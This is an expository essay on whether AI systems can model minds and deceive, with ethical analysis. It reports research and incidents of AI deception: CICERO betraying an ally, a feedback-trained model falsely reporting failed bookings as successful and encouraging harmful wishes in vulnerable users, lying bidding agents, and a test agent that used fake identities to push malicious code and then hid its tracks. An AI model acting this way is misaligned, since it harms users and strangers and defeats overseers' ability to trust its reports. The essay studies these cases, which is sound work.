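### What a chatbot can infer about its user

Chatbots can gather information about users from what those users tell them. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) reviews evidence that models can infer sensitive facts about people from text and images, and personality traits from ordinary chats. These inferences can build up over repeated conversations. Some systems also use records of what people do on their computers to predict their next actions and goals.

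The methods for inferring facts about a person from text are simple. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) has a model read one person's Reddit comments and give its three best guesses about a personal attribute. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), a model reads a conversation and lists the user's habits, background, goals and communication style, with a reason and a confidence score for each. Details the user states explicitly score at least 0.9, and speculative guesses score less than 0.3. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) applies the idea to agents with long-term memory. After every five sessions, a model reads the accumulated summaries and picks the most likely value for each of 24 items about the user.

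These tests mostly concern facts and traits, but a deceiver also needs to know what the user believes. Learning that a buyer has a new baby suggests to a seller what she cares about, but not what she thinks an inspection proves. She may reveal that herself by writing "it passed its inspection, so the brakes must be fine", and the seller can then use that belief to mislead her. Good results at guessing someone's age or job also don't show that a system can predict what that person will conclude from a misleading remark, which is harder to check.

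### Which objections matter for deception?

A model may have seen the classic stories and their answers during training. That possibility weakens the early results, including GPT-4's adult-level scores, but it is less of a concern with new games. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model try to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. Each copy had a profession, and some of the words fitted one profession or the other. If only the first copy knows both professions, it should choose the word that fits its partner's profession, because the partner cannot know which word fits the first copy's.

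When the players' knowledge was uneven, Gemini 3.1 Pro coordinated in this way nearly 100% of the time, while most of the other models, many of them small, did so only 20–30% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro did equally well when both players knew both professions. When neither player knew the other's profession, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless the prompt told it to think about what its partner knew. Memorised stories cannot easily explain its successes, but its failures show that the ability still depends on the situation.

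Another objection is that models match patterns and do not think about minds at all. To test this, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, examined the internal components of two open models. They compared false-belief stories with stories about photographs, since a photograph of an object still shows it in its old place after someone moves it. They also used computer code in which a copied list keeps its old values when the original changes. Much the same components responded in all three cases when a record no longer matched the present facts, even though photographs and lists have no minds. In one model, the researchers added the signal from the photograph stories to those components during a belief story. This pushed the model towards the opposite answer at least as strongly as the signal from belief stories did.

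These models therefore seem to do more than repeat familiar stories, though they may have no component that deals only with minds. The lack of one would hardly matter for deception, since general machinery for tracking outdated records can also track a target's false beliefs.

A system that relies on pattern-matching can fail when the pattern stops holding. *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) studied a party game in which villagers try to vote out hidden werewolves. When GPT-4.1 played every role, the villagers won all 11 ordinary games, where it makes sense to vote out the most suspicious player. Mittal then replaced one villager with a Jester, who wins by being voted out and so tries to look suspicious. The villagers' success rate fell to 35%. The werewolves also lose if the Jester wins, but in most games they helped to vote the Jester out on the first day. A deceiver that relies on such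 cues will do well with typical targets but badly with unusual ones, as the sales program did with the scrap dealer.

The most relevant objection is that skill on story tests transfers poorly to live conversation, where a deceiver would meet its target. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B with methods that raise scores on story tests. None of the methods produced a statistically significant improvement when the models helped simulated users with mathematics, code or documents. GPT-4o became somewhat better at emotional support, but in a study with 100 people the gains were often too small for users to notice. A higher test score is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will handle a person. The study does not show that the original models handled people badly.

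Moore and colleagues' later experiments give a reason not to be reassured by AI systems' weak mind-modelling. When people replaced the program as the target, o3 persuaded them 51% of the time without seeing what they knew or wanted, compared with 34% for human persuaders, a difference that was not statistically significant. People may volunteer information that the program did not provide, or respond to rhetoric that it ignored. Whether tailoring an argument to its target makes it more persuasive is a separate question.

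A deceiver's model of its target only has to be accurate enough to be useful, and how accurate that is depends on what the deceiver would lose by failing. If Ivan's trust and Donald's communicative skill are both 0.8, as before, a reckless dealer (threshold 0.25) needs to be only about 39% confident in his model of Ivan before he lies, while a cautious one (threshold 0.75) would not lie even if he were certain how Ivan reasons. A program that sends a fraudulent offer to thousands of strangers can succeed even if it misjudges most of them, but an assistant that needs one person's continued trust may lose it with a single mistake.

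## Can a machine intend to deceive, and where would the motive come from?

When a program sends fraudulent offers to thousands of strangers, the motive is that of the fraudster who wants their money. The program doesn't have to want anything, and few people would say that it intends to deceive. The question is harder when a system finds its own way to mislead someone while pursuing a goal. Some hold that only people can have intentions. Others think that a state that functions like an intention is enough, or that intention doesn't matter if the machine keeps creating false beliefs.

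### Do only people have intentions?

*AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) responds to two arguments against crediting language models with beliefs of their own. The first is that the models learn only from text, with no contact with the things it describes, so they don't mean anything by the sentences they produce. The second is that a model plays roles, such as a professor or a sports fan, depending on the prompt, and no more believes what these characters say than an actor does. Park and colleagues reply that a system can learn to play deceptive roles, sometimes unexpectedly, and that a system that only predicts words can still predict misleading ones.

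One example is CICERO, a program that Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players make and break alliances. Meta tried to make it honest, partly by training it on truthful messages. In one game CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack.

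Meta wanted CICERO to win but had worked to prevent this kind of betrayal, so if only people have intentions, nobody intended to deceive England and the promise was a kind of accident. But CICERO had already made its plan with Germany when it made the promise, which helped France only because England believed it. An opponent most needs to know that CICERO is likely to do something similar whenever it helps to win, and calling the promise an accident leaves this out. The view is more convincing as a claim about responsibility, since Meta, unlike CICERO, can answer for how CICERO was trained.

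Park and colleagues also think there are good arguments that some AI systems really have beliefs and goals. They draw on functionalism, the view that a state counts as a belief because of the role it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. Octopuses and mammals can both feel pain, for example, although their brains have very different structures. But functionalists disagree about what the role involves. Some think it is enough that beliefs and goals explain how a system acts, and CICERO would probably qualify. Others also require internal representations that have content and cause behaviour, and whether AI systems have those is an open question.

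### Reading intention from behaviour

*Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) defines an agent's beliefs and intentions by how it behaves and how it would behave if things were different. The main example is a war game. An army is strong nine times out of ten and otherwise weak, and only the army knows which. It either defends its position or retreats, and the enemy sees this before deciding whether to attack. The enemy wants to attack only if the army is weak.

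The army scores 2 points if the enemy doesn't attack. It scores another point for doing what suits it, which means defending if it is strong and retreating if it is weak. A weak army therefore has these possible scores:

| Weak army's choice | Enemy attacks | Enemy doesn't attack |
|---|---|---|
| Retreat | 1 | 3 |
| Defend | 0 | 2 |

Suppose the enemy attacks only armies that retreat. A weak army then scores 1 by retreating and 2 by defending, so it defends. A strong army defends too, so the enemy learns nothing from seeing a defence. But nine armies in ten are strong, so the enemy is right 90% of the time if it leaves a defending army alone.

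Under Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent believes a claim if it acts as though it knew the claim was true, and would have acted differently had it known the claim was false. The enemy holds back, as it would if it knew the army was strong, but would attack if it knew the army was weak. It therefore believes the army is strong, and this belief is false when the army is weak.

An agent intends an effect if it would have chosen differently had the effect been certain to happen anyway. For example, a weak army that defends would retreat if the enemy were never going to attack, because retreating would then score 3 and defending would score 2. The army therefore defends in order to prevent the attack.

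The last condition is that the deceiver doesn't share the target's false belief. This excludes honest mistakes, such as when a tennis umpire wrongly believes a ball landed in and says so. The weak army meets the condition because it would defend whether it was strong or weak, so its behaviour gives no sign that it believes it is strong. But a strong army also defends in either case, so by this definition it doesn't believe it is strong, even though it can see that it is. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour may not be enough to identify an agent's beliefs and intentions.

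Under their definition, a deceiver must intend the target to make a particular decision, but it doesn't have to represent the target's beliefs. The definition can therefore cover cases that Sarkadi and colleagues exclude, such as the sales program that learned by trial and error to call every car safe. Whether that program intends the sale depends on whether one applies the test to its training or to the finished program. Training favoured the word "safe" because it sold cars, but the finished program also says it to customers who have already decided to buy, when the word makes no difference to the sale.

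Researchers have no table of scores to consult for a language model's motives. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) imagine a chatbot that falsely tells a user there is strong clinical evidence that a supplement treats anxiety. The model may lack the facts and produce a plausible sentence. It may have the facts but agree with the user because training rewarded agreement. Or it may have a goal, such as keeping the user engaged, that the false belief serves. Since the sentence is the same in each case, researchers can try to tell them apart by changing the incentives to see whether the answer changes, or by checking the model's reasoning and internal workings for signs that it represents the false belief as useful.

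### Setting intention aside

Park and colleagues avoid this difficulty by leaving intention out of their definition. For them, an AI system deceives if it systematically causes false beliefs as a way of achieving something other than truth. Like Sharkey and Sharkey, they are mainly concerned with preventing harm.

This requires some way to distinguish a systematic pattern from ordinary error. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, suggest three signs. The false statement becomes more likely when it is more useful to the system, it recurs in similar situations, and it changes what the listener does. On this account, a model that invents a reference and happens to impress a reader has made an error, but one that reliably invents references where they win trust is deceiving, and we can say so without asking what it intended. But the first sign and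 the test for functional intention both concern whether the behaviour depends on its usefulness, so the two positions are closer in practice than they sound.

Park and colleagues define deception more broadly. They count a model as deceptive when it repeats the myth that cracking your knuckles can cause arthritis, because it learned to imitate what people write and not to say what is true. On the narrower definition this is an error, which better training data might fix. Their broader definition is useful for deciding which behaviour deserves attention, and functional intention helps predict what the system will do next.

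### Are language models just bullshitting?

A different objection is that language models are too indifferent to truth to lie. In its basic training, a model learns to produce likely continuations of text. Much of its output is true because true sentences are often likely, but this training does not aim at truth. Some philosophers conclude that the models produce bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, because they don't keep track of the facts, which a liar must do.

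*Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some support for the view that models are indifferent to truth. It introduces an index of this indifference and reports that training on human feedback made bullshit significantly worse. The tests included 2,400 scenarios covering 100 AI assistants. But one of the four forms of bullshit it counts is paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. Paltering became more common when models reasoned step by step before answering, and it is hard to do reliably without some regard for the facts.

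A speaker who doesn't care whether a claim is true can still have an aim in making it. A seller who calls a car the "safest car on the lot" without having looked at it still wants to impress the buyer. Ward and colleagues follow Thomas Carson's broader definition of deception, so on their account a bullshitter who wants to make a sale can deceive.

The seller's other behaviour can show whether he is lying or bullshitting. A liar who knows the brakes are bad will keep the test drive away from hills, but a bullshitter has no reason to. If a machine takes steps to hide something only when it is true, the machine is not indifferent to the truth.

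### An instruction to deceive

Whether a machine lies or bullshits, the false belief must serve some purpose. In the simplest case, a person supplies the motive.

Hagendorff (2023), in *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models*, gave models a story in which someone wants to see an expensive object and asks which of two rooms it is in. The story contains no reason to mislead this person, and GPT-4 recommended the wrong room in only 0.4% of cases. In another version, GPT-4 first had to imagine that its wealth was at stake and other people were its rivals, and describe how it would get its way, by unethical means if necessary. After that, it recommended the wrong room in about 60% of cases, although the instruction had not mentioned the room or told it to lie.

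In a similar task, GPT-4 had to label one of two boxes "expensive". It mislabelled the boxes in 23% of cases without the instruction and 91% with it. Hagendorff sees the unprompted deception as a sign of slight misalignment. But the model gained nothing from the wrong label, so some of these answers may have been mistakes.

The view that only people have intentions fits these cases best. The motive comes from whoever wrote the instruction, as it does with the fraudster's program. That person may not be the user. Hagendorff points out that a third party could instruct a model in advance to mislead unsuspecting users.

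### A commercial aim

A company can get deception without asking for it if it rewards a system for sales or for the time people spend with it, and leaves the system to discover what works. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes that companies have a commercial interest in training models on user satisfaction or engagement, because this can increase use of their platforms. It also cites earlier research on recommender systems, which choose what people see online, showing that such training can create incentives to influence people in harmful ways.

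Direct evidence that rewarding engagement makes chatbots deceive is thin, and the engagement motive in Shi and colleagues' supplement story is hypothetical. There is better evidence about competition for business. *Chinese-powered AI agents show the same deception as their US rivals* (Stan, 2026) describes a trial, covered in a Reuters review, in which researchers had AI agents bid for contracts in a simulated tender. Agents using models from Alibaba and Moonshot made at least one false statement in 88% of rounds, and those using a DeepSeek model did so in 84%. When the agents learned from earlier rounds, they lied 12 to 20 percentage points more often. American models had similar results.

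False statements in bids became more common as the agents gained experience, as one would expect if they had learned that exaggeration helps to win contracts. If the statements were mistakes about what the bidder could deliver, experience should have made them rarer, if it changed them at all.

### Training that rewards approval

Developers usually train chatbots on ratings from paid reviewers, and they are increasingly interested in also using ratings from ordinary users. People can give a high rating to an answer that misleads them, so this training may reward deception even if no one wants it to.

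Williams and colleagues tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. Because of its safety training, the model was almost entirely well behaved in most of their test settings before the experiment. Other language models played the users and gave its replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers trained the model to give more of the replies these users liked and fewer of those they disliked, then repeated the process with the updated model.

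In one setting, a user asked the model to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when the model mentioned the error. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it asked whether the user really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

The researchers then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the false claims about bookings, but the model being trained learned to talk users out of booking instead. It behaved like a seller with a reason to try another method when the first fails, except that the search happened during training rather than during a conversation.

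Talking someone out of a trip makes sense only if the booking has failed, which suggests that the model was not indifferent to the facts. But it had been trained on failed bookings, so it could have learned both responses as habits. Testing this would require checking what it said after a successful booking.

In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist about harmful wishes, such as a temptation to use drugs. Some of these users, whom the researchers called "gameable", gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged them, while the rest did not. The gameable users' background descriptions made them seem gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent.

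Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to pick them out and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could get the highest score only by telling the two groups apart, because encouraging everyone would lose the approval of the other 98% and encouraging nobody would miss the extra approval available from the 2%. The model scored about the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, since it behaved normally with nearly everyone.

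This case is mainly manipulation, because the model can encourage someone without saying anything false. It partly meets the test for functional intention, since the model acted differently with people who would not have approved. But the researchers found that the exact difference between the two descriptions did not matter, so the model may have been responding to whatever cue predicted approval in training. It would be better evidence of mind-modelling if the model held back with a user who had the usual cue but would have objected.

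The researchers also let the model write out its reasoning before replying. In that reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and it often showed a willingness to deceive or manipulate people for their supposed benefit. This would be evidence of intent if the written reasoning reflected how the model reached its answer, but such reasoning does not always do so, and Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from it.

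The experiments had no real users, and how much of this behaviour appears in practice would depend partly on how often real people reward harmful answers. Williams and colleagues did find similar effects in larger models, and they cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human ratings led models to mislead the raters.

### The agent's own task

An agent can also have a motive to deceive because someone else's false belief would help it finish an ordinary job. In a simple example from Hagendorff's 2023 tests, a burglar asks which of two rooms holds an expensive object. The prompt gives the model the goal of preventing the theft but does not tell it to lie. GPT-4 sent the burglar to the wrong room in 98% of cases, while older models did little better than chance.

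In a harder version, the burglar already expects a trick, so the way to mislead him is to tell the truth. GPT-4 managed this double bluff in 12% of cases, but in 70% when the prompt asked it to think step by step about what everyone knew and intended.

Hagendorff holds that language models have no intentions, so he wrote the goal into the prompt. He also offered only two possible answers, in a situation where most people would approve of deceiving. The tests show that GPT-4 could choose deception as a means to an end, but not how readily it would do so in real work, and Hagendorff does not claim that they do.

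In July 2026, an agent tried to deceive a real person during its task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI gave them internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters to measure the most they could do.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how an agent using Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several online identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

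AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Most came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so there were far fewer than 19 independent cases.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive, and AISI concludes that it did so to complete the challenge. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the limits of the task. But agents also went beyond those limits in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI had not specifically told them to avoid deceiving outsiders, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction.

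The invented identities are good evidence of functional intention, because they could help the agent only if the maintainer took them for real people. The agent also edited its earlier activity, which is the kind of concealment that distinguishes a liar from a bullshitter. This is stronger evidence than the false statements in the simulated tender, some of which may have been errors. But the evidence comes from one episode, and a controlled test would have to check whether the agent stopped using the false identities when they no longer helped with the task.

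Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, reports two expert reactions. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, emphasises the role of the people who set up the test: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She says that talk of an AI "going rogue" can obscure the human decisions behind the incident. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that studies AI scheming, emphasises that agents repeatedly chose routes their operators had not authorised. He points out that similar behaviour has appeared in models from several developers, although those companies have billions of dollars in financial incentives to prevent it.

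Mitchell is right that people chose the goal and gave the agent the means to pursue it. But they had asked it to attack a simulated network, and the maintainer was not part of the exercise. The agent's aim came from its task, and it arrived at the idea of deceiving him while pursuing that aim. It did not need malice or a wish of its own to survive or gain power. Any task can create a motive to deceive if someone's false belief would help complete it, so such motives are hard to rule out by choosing harmless goals.

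AISI could not establish whether the agent knew that the maintainer was real. If the agent thought he was a character in the exercise, its motive resembled that of the machine in Turing's imitation game, where deceiving the interrogator is part of the rules, and it might be honest with someone it knew was real. If it knew he was real, its safety training failed to stop it from deceiving a stranger for the sake of a test. The evidence so far is mixed, and AISI has seen no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing.

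## Why is the combination thought worse than either part, and could it ever be acceptable?

To get malicious code past an open-source maintainer, the agent in AISI's tests needed an idea of what would persuade him and a reason to use that idea against him. Sarkadi and colleagues took a dark view of machines with both the ability and the motive, and later work supplies enough reasons to build an argument:

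1. A machine that models its target can pick the statement most likely to mislead that particular person.
2. Deception fitted to the target is hard to notice, because the machine can build it from true statements, omissions and things the target already believes.
3. If one approach fails, the machine can predict what would work instead and switch.
4. Software can repeat all this with many people at little cost.
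5. The target usually cannot model the machine as well as the machine models the target.
6. When a machine deceives someone, it may be unclear who has to answer for it.
7. Deception is wrong, and it is worse when it succeeds more often, goes unnoticed, reaches more people and leaves nobody to answer for it.

Therefore, a machine with both the ability and the motive is more dangerous than a machine with only one of them.

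The first five premises are empirical. The sixth is only partly empirical, because it depends on both whom people and courts hold responsible and whom they should hold responsible. The seventh is a moral claim.

### How well do the premises hold up?

Tailoring a deception to its victim matters most when doing so takes little effort. A human con artist can study one victim closely or send the same letter to thousands, but has no time to study thousands of victims and write each a different letter. A program could do that. Street (2024), in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, points out that adapting a powerful open model is getting cheaper, so bad actors or advertisers could use such models widely to influence what people buy or how they vote.

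Tailoring also makes deception harder to expose. If a program tells everyone that an unsafe car is safe, one mechanic can expose the lie for all of them, but no mechanic will hear the claim if the program makes it only to people who can't check it. The chatbot therapist in Williams and colleagues' experiments got past standard tests in much the same way, because it gave harmful encouragement only to the few users who would approve. According to Street, users may also not notice what a system has left out of an answer or how it has played on their emotions.

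The evidence for precision is mixed. In Moore and colleagues' experiment, o3 could use information about its target but was bad at getting it by asking questions. A machine that models people badly will lose some of the advantages described in the first three premises, though it can still easily repeat its mistakes.

It is also uncertain how far machines outmatch their targets. Alon and colleagues proved that a shallow modeller cannot see through a deeper one, but only for formal agents. Street cites evidence that most people can follow about five nested mental states, counting their own, and warns that a model able to go further might reason in ways people can't understand. But even GPT-6 Sol was wrong on most questions at about that depth when it answered immediately. An ordinary imbalance of information may matter more, because a chatbot can store everything a user tells it, while the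 user sees its replies but not how it chose them.

Sharkey and Sharkey argue that a robot cannot be to blame, because it does only what people have programmed or trained it to do. They discuss an experiment in which robots evolved the ability to send misleading signals to one another. People designed the conditions and the goal that produced this behaviour, even though nobody programmed it directly. Sharkey and Sharkey hold developers and sellers partly responsible for harmful deceptions that they should have foreseen, though so many people contribute to a robot that it can be hard to say which of them are responsible. However, Kneer (2021) found that people blame a lying robot about as much as a lying human, which could take attention away from whoever profits from the lie.

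### What makes deception wrong?

Immanuel Kant held that we must never treat other people merely as means to our own ends. People choose by reasoning from their beliefs, and a deceiver plants a false belief to direct that reasoning toward the choice the deceiver wants. *Why Police Shouldn't Be Allowed to Lie to Suspects* uses this idea to argue against a common interrogation tactic. Officers who lie try to subvert a suspect's ability to reason and choose, which the essay argues is wrong even when they aim to punish the guilty.

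Mind-modelling makes this kind of wrong easier to see. Donald's lie about the BMW works because he can rely on Ivan to follow the sensible rule of buying a car if it is safe. Ivan becomes easier for Donald to use as his reasoning becomes more reliable.

Kant prohibited all lies, even white lies and lies to a murderer who comes to the door looking for his victim. Korsgaard (1986) writes in *The right to lie* that Kant's theory seems to leave us powerless against evil, because it tells us to live up to an ideal whatever other people are doing.

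A strict ban on lying also misses much of what a mind-modelling machine could do. The marketing machine described earlier doesn't need to make a false statement, because it relies on customers to assume that a quarter is more than a third. In *Should My Agent Lie for Me?*, Sarkadi and colleagues note that even Kant's ban would permit this, since the customers mislead themselves. *Lying, Deception and Kant* argues that Kant's underlying reasons would rule out all intentional deception, but that this goes too far. Even someone who thinks lying is always wrong would let a hunted woman hang her hat at a distance to draw her enemy's fire. A Kantian therefore needs a principle other than a ban on false statements to forbid the advertisement while permitting the decoy hat.

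On the Kantian view, a wrong requires a moral agent, since only someone who can act on moral reasons can have duties. If a dealer uses a sales program to mislead his customers, the dealer wrongs them. It is harder to say who wrongs a customer when a model learns in training to claim that a failed booking succeeded, although nobody wanted the model to learn this.

A second view is that deception is wrong because it abuses trust. Listeners rely on speakers to follow norms such as being truthful, polite and relevant, which Bridewell and Isaac call "standing norms" in *Reasoning About Deceit*. On their account, a speaker deceives when another goal outranks these norms, as when a salesman cares more about selling the car than about being truthful. On this view, a machine's deception can be wrong even if the machine is not a moral agent. A company that markets a chatbot as an honest adviser invites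 people to rely on the chatbot, and the company betrays them if it lets the chatbot mislead them for profit.

A third view is that deception is wrong because of its consequences. Someone who holds this view can condemn a harmful system without finding a moral agent, just as an engineer can condemn faulty brakes. Sharkey and Sharkey take this approach and judge robot deception by its likely effects on individuals and society, whatever anyone intended. They contrast their approach with that of the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who holds that an imaginary relationship with a robot is wrong even if it makes someone happier, because it violates a duty to see the world as it is.

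The consequence-based view is the easiest to apply to machines, but it depends on predictions. Undiscovered deception is also easy to undercount, because victims who never find out don't complain.

### When is a robot's deception a betrayal?

In *Robot Betrayal*, the philosopher John Danaher distinguishes three kinds of deception by robots. A robot may mislead people about the outside world, as when a medical robot exaggerates an illness to sell treatment. It may also appear to have a feeling or ability it lacks, or hide an ability it has. Danaher's example of the last kind is a robot that turns its eyes away from someone while a hidden camera keeps recording.

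Danaher judges the medical robot by the same standard as a person, so if it would be wrong for a person to mislead a patient in this way, it is wrong for the robot.

His view of apparent feelings is more controversial. He argues that we cannot observe another person's mind directly, so we judge whether a partner loves us by how the partner behaves, and that we should judge robots by the same standard. If a robot's caring behaviour is rich and consistent enough, we are entitled to treat the care as genuine, and the robot does not deceive us merely by being a robot. Painted eyes would fail this test, because the robot would do nothing else that suggests it can see.

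Musiał (2023) replies in *Criticizing Danaher's Approach to Superficial State Deception* that the same behaviour can mean different things. Suppose a man acts lovingly but refuses to marry. One partner may conclude that his love is false, while the next thinks the same behaviour is genuine. To decide who is right, we need to know why he behaves as he does. The objection is especially strong for chatbots. If training rewarded a chatbot for replies that users liked, it would learn to sound caring whether or not it cared, so its warmth is weak evidence of care.

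Danaher thinks hidden abilities are the most serious case. He draws on the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between "thin" relations, such as a contract with a shop, and "thick" ones, such as friendship and family. People in thick relations share a history and a sense of belonging, and they owe each other loyalty. Betrayal gives the person betrayed good reason to reconsider what the whole relationship meant. Danaher argues that some robots can enter thick relations, partly because companies sell them as companions and because they share in people's lives. A robot in such a relation betrays its user if it secretly acts against her.

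Suppose a woman confides in a companion robot for a year, then learns that it was passing her worries to an advertiser. She has lost some privacy, and she also has to reinterpret a year of apparent kindness. If the robot used a model of her weaknesses to work out what she would buy while seeming only to listen, that model could be part of the betrayal.

Danaher assesses any such case by asking whose motives the robot's signals serve. He calls this the Cyrano question, after the play in which Roxane falls in love with Christian because of letters Cyrano wrote. He also rejects the defence a manufacturer might offer, that the robot owes its loyalty to the company, because the user is the one who shares a life with the robot.

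Sharkey and Sharkey disagree with Danaher about whether a robot's apparent feelings deceive people and about how much betrayal matters. They argue that a robot that seems to care deceives people, because current robots have no feelings, and that this deception can do harm even if the robot hides nothing. A child might come to prefer a companion that always agrees. An older person's family might visit less because they think the robot meets her need for company. People who overestimate a robot's understanding might leave it in charge of a child, although it may not be able to tell whether the child is using scissors for a craft project or is about to poke them into a toaster. Sharkey and Sharkey acknowledge that the risks to children are speculative, because the experiments that could confirm them would be unethical.

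Telling users that they are dealing with a machine may not solve the problem. *The Parasitic Nature of Social AI* describes "partial deception", in which people know that a robot is a machine but still begin to care for it or hesitate to hurt it.

*Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (Rosero, Dula and colleagues, 2024) tested how people judge Danaher's three kinds of deception. Each of the 498 participants read one of three stories.

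| What the robot does | What it misleads people about | Average approval (−100 to 100) | Share who called it deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her dead husband will be home soon | The outside world | +22.7 | 55% |
| Complains to a co-worker that it will be sore tomorrow | An apparent feeling | −39.3 | 55% |
| Secretly films a guest while cleaning a rented house | A hidden ability | −74.6 | 73% |

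Participants agreed with Danaher that the hidden ability was the worst. But most also called the feigned soreness deceptive, and the same proportion said this of the outright lie about the husband. This suggests that they don't share his view of apparent feelings, though one sentence about soreness might not meet his standard for rich and consistent behaviour.

The story about filming also does little to support his account of betrayal. The guest had only just met the cleaning robot, so they had no thick relation to betray. Participants may simply have objected to secret filming. Most of them said that someone besides the robot was also being deceptive, usually the owner or manager of the house. The study used only one story for each kind of deception, so its results cannot separate the effect of the kind of deception from the effects of the story's other details.

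### What would people lose if machines couldn't model minds?

Street argues that the ability to model other minds, which makes manipulation possible, also makes a machine useful. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a tax return may want an accountant, a completed form or an explanation of how tax works. A system can give better help if it infers which of these the person wants. It could also pitch an explanation at the right level, respond sensibly to distress, or refuse a request because it infers that the user means to hurt someone.

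Poor mind-modelling is also dangerous. Street imagines an assistant that mistakes a user's complaints about his boss for a wish to resign, and sends the resignation email. The assistant has no motive to deceive anyone, and a better model of the user would have prevented the error. In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, Briggs adds that people may trick a well-meaning machine into doing wrong, so it needs sophisticated abilities to protect itself.

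A more accurate model of other minds does not guarantee better behaviour, though. Street cites research finding that children who led bullying had a better theory of mind than their followers or victims. A chatbot that accurately predicts what will please its user may tell him what he wants to hear, even when that hinders what he is trying to achieve.

Will Bridewell, a computer scientist, and Alistair Isaac, a philosopher, go further than Street. They think robots should sometimes deceive, and that robots need theory of mind both to deceive and to recognise deception. In their example, a used-car salesman makes a false claim about a car's wheels. A machine can correct an honest error by giving him better information, but it may need to challenge a lie. To tell the two apart, it has to consider what he believes and wants.

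Isaac illustrates the case for deception with HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which has orders to conceal the purpose of a mission from the crew. He told Gizmodo in 2017 that HAL kills because nobody programmed it to lie well enough to keep the secret. For a real-world argument, he uses Kant's example of a murderer who asks where his intended victim is. A robot that can lie could send the murderer the wrong way instead of only staying silent.

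The example of the murderer is a strong reason to allow some exception, but most motives for deception are harder to judge. In Bridewell and Isaac's account, a robot deceives whenever some goal outranks its usual norms, whether that goal is saving a life or selling a car. The designer therefore has to make sure that only good goals can outrank honesty. The chatbot therapist, which almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, shows why this is difficult.

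Bridewell told Gizmodo that nobody has to believe what a robot says, since people weigh a statement's source and content before accepting it. This is reassuring when the deceiver knows little about its target. But Donald estimates how much Ivan trusts him before lying to him, so he plans around Ivan's scepticism.

### A white lie, a dementia patient and a negotiating agent

Bridewell and Isaac imagine that Will wants to know whether he is a great singer, so he asks his friend Alistair. Alistair says, "Yeah, man, you're the best!" Will then auditions for *American Idol*, and the judges laugh until they cry.

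Kant would condemn the lie whatever came of it. On the view based on consequences, the lie was harmless until Will acted on it, so a friend who can predict the audition should tell the truth. On the view based on trust, it matters what Will was relying on. Friends often expect encouragement from each other and may know to discount it, but someone may ask a chatbot for its opinion to escape that politeness. The case for white lies is therefore weaker for a machine that people use as an adviser. A machine that models its user well should also be able to tell when he needs an honest answer. It could spare his feelings truthfully, by praising his effort and suggesting a singing teacher before he auditions.

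The woman with Alzheimer's is a harder case. In Rosero and colleagues' story, Maria asks when her husband Steven will be home. He died about three years ago, but her illness keeps her from remembering. The robot tells her he will be home soon. The truth may cause her fresh grief, and if the robot ignores her she will probably ask again.

On average, participants approved of the lie, but their ratings varied widely. Among those who gave a common justification, most said the lie prevented harm, and the rest said it spared her feelings. Sharkey and Sharkey also accept that some deceptions help people with dementia. Some care homes give residents baby dolls, which can comfort them and prompt conversation. Many residents come to believe their doll is a real baby, and some give up their own bed for it.

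A Kantian could object that Maria's illness makes it more important to respect whatever ability to reason she has left. Someone who puts trust first would ask who authorised the lie and whether it serves Maria or her carers' convenience. The strongest case for the lie rests on its consequences, and depends on the robot having no better option. The story rules out ignoring Maria or calling her doctor every time, but the robot could ask her to talk about Steven. If that calmed her, the lie would be unnecessary, but if she kept asking and became more distressed, the case for it would be stronger.

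Sharkey and Sharkey propose prohibiting robots in sensitive settings, such as the care of vulnerable older people, unless the manufacturer can provide convincing evidence that the robots improve wellbeing. Evidence that a comforting lie calms people like Maria would count in a robot's favour, but the manufacturer would also have to show that their families don't start visiting less.

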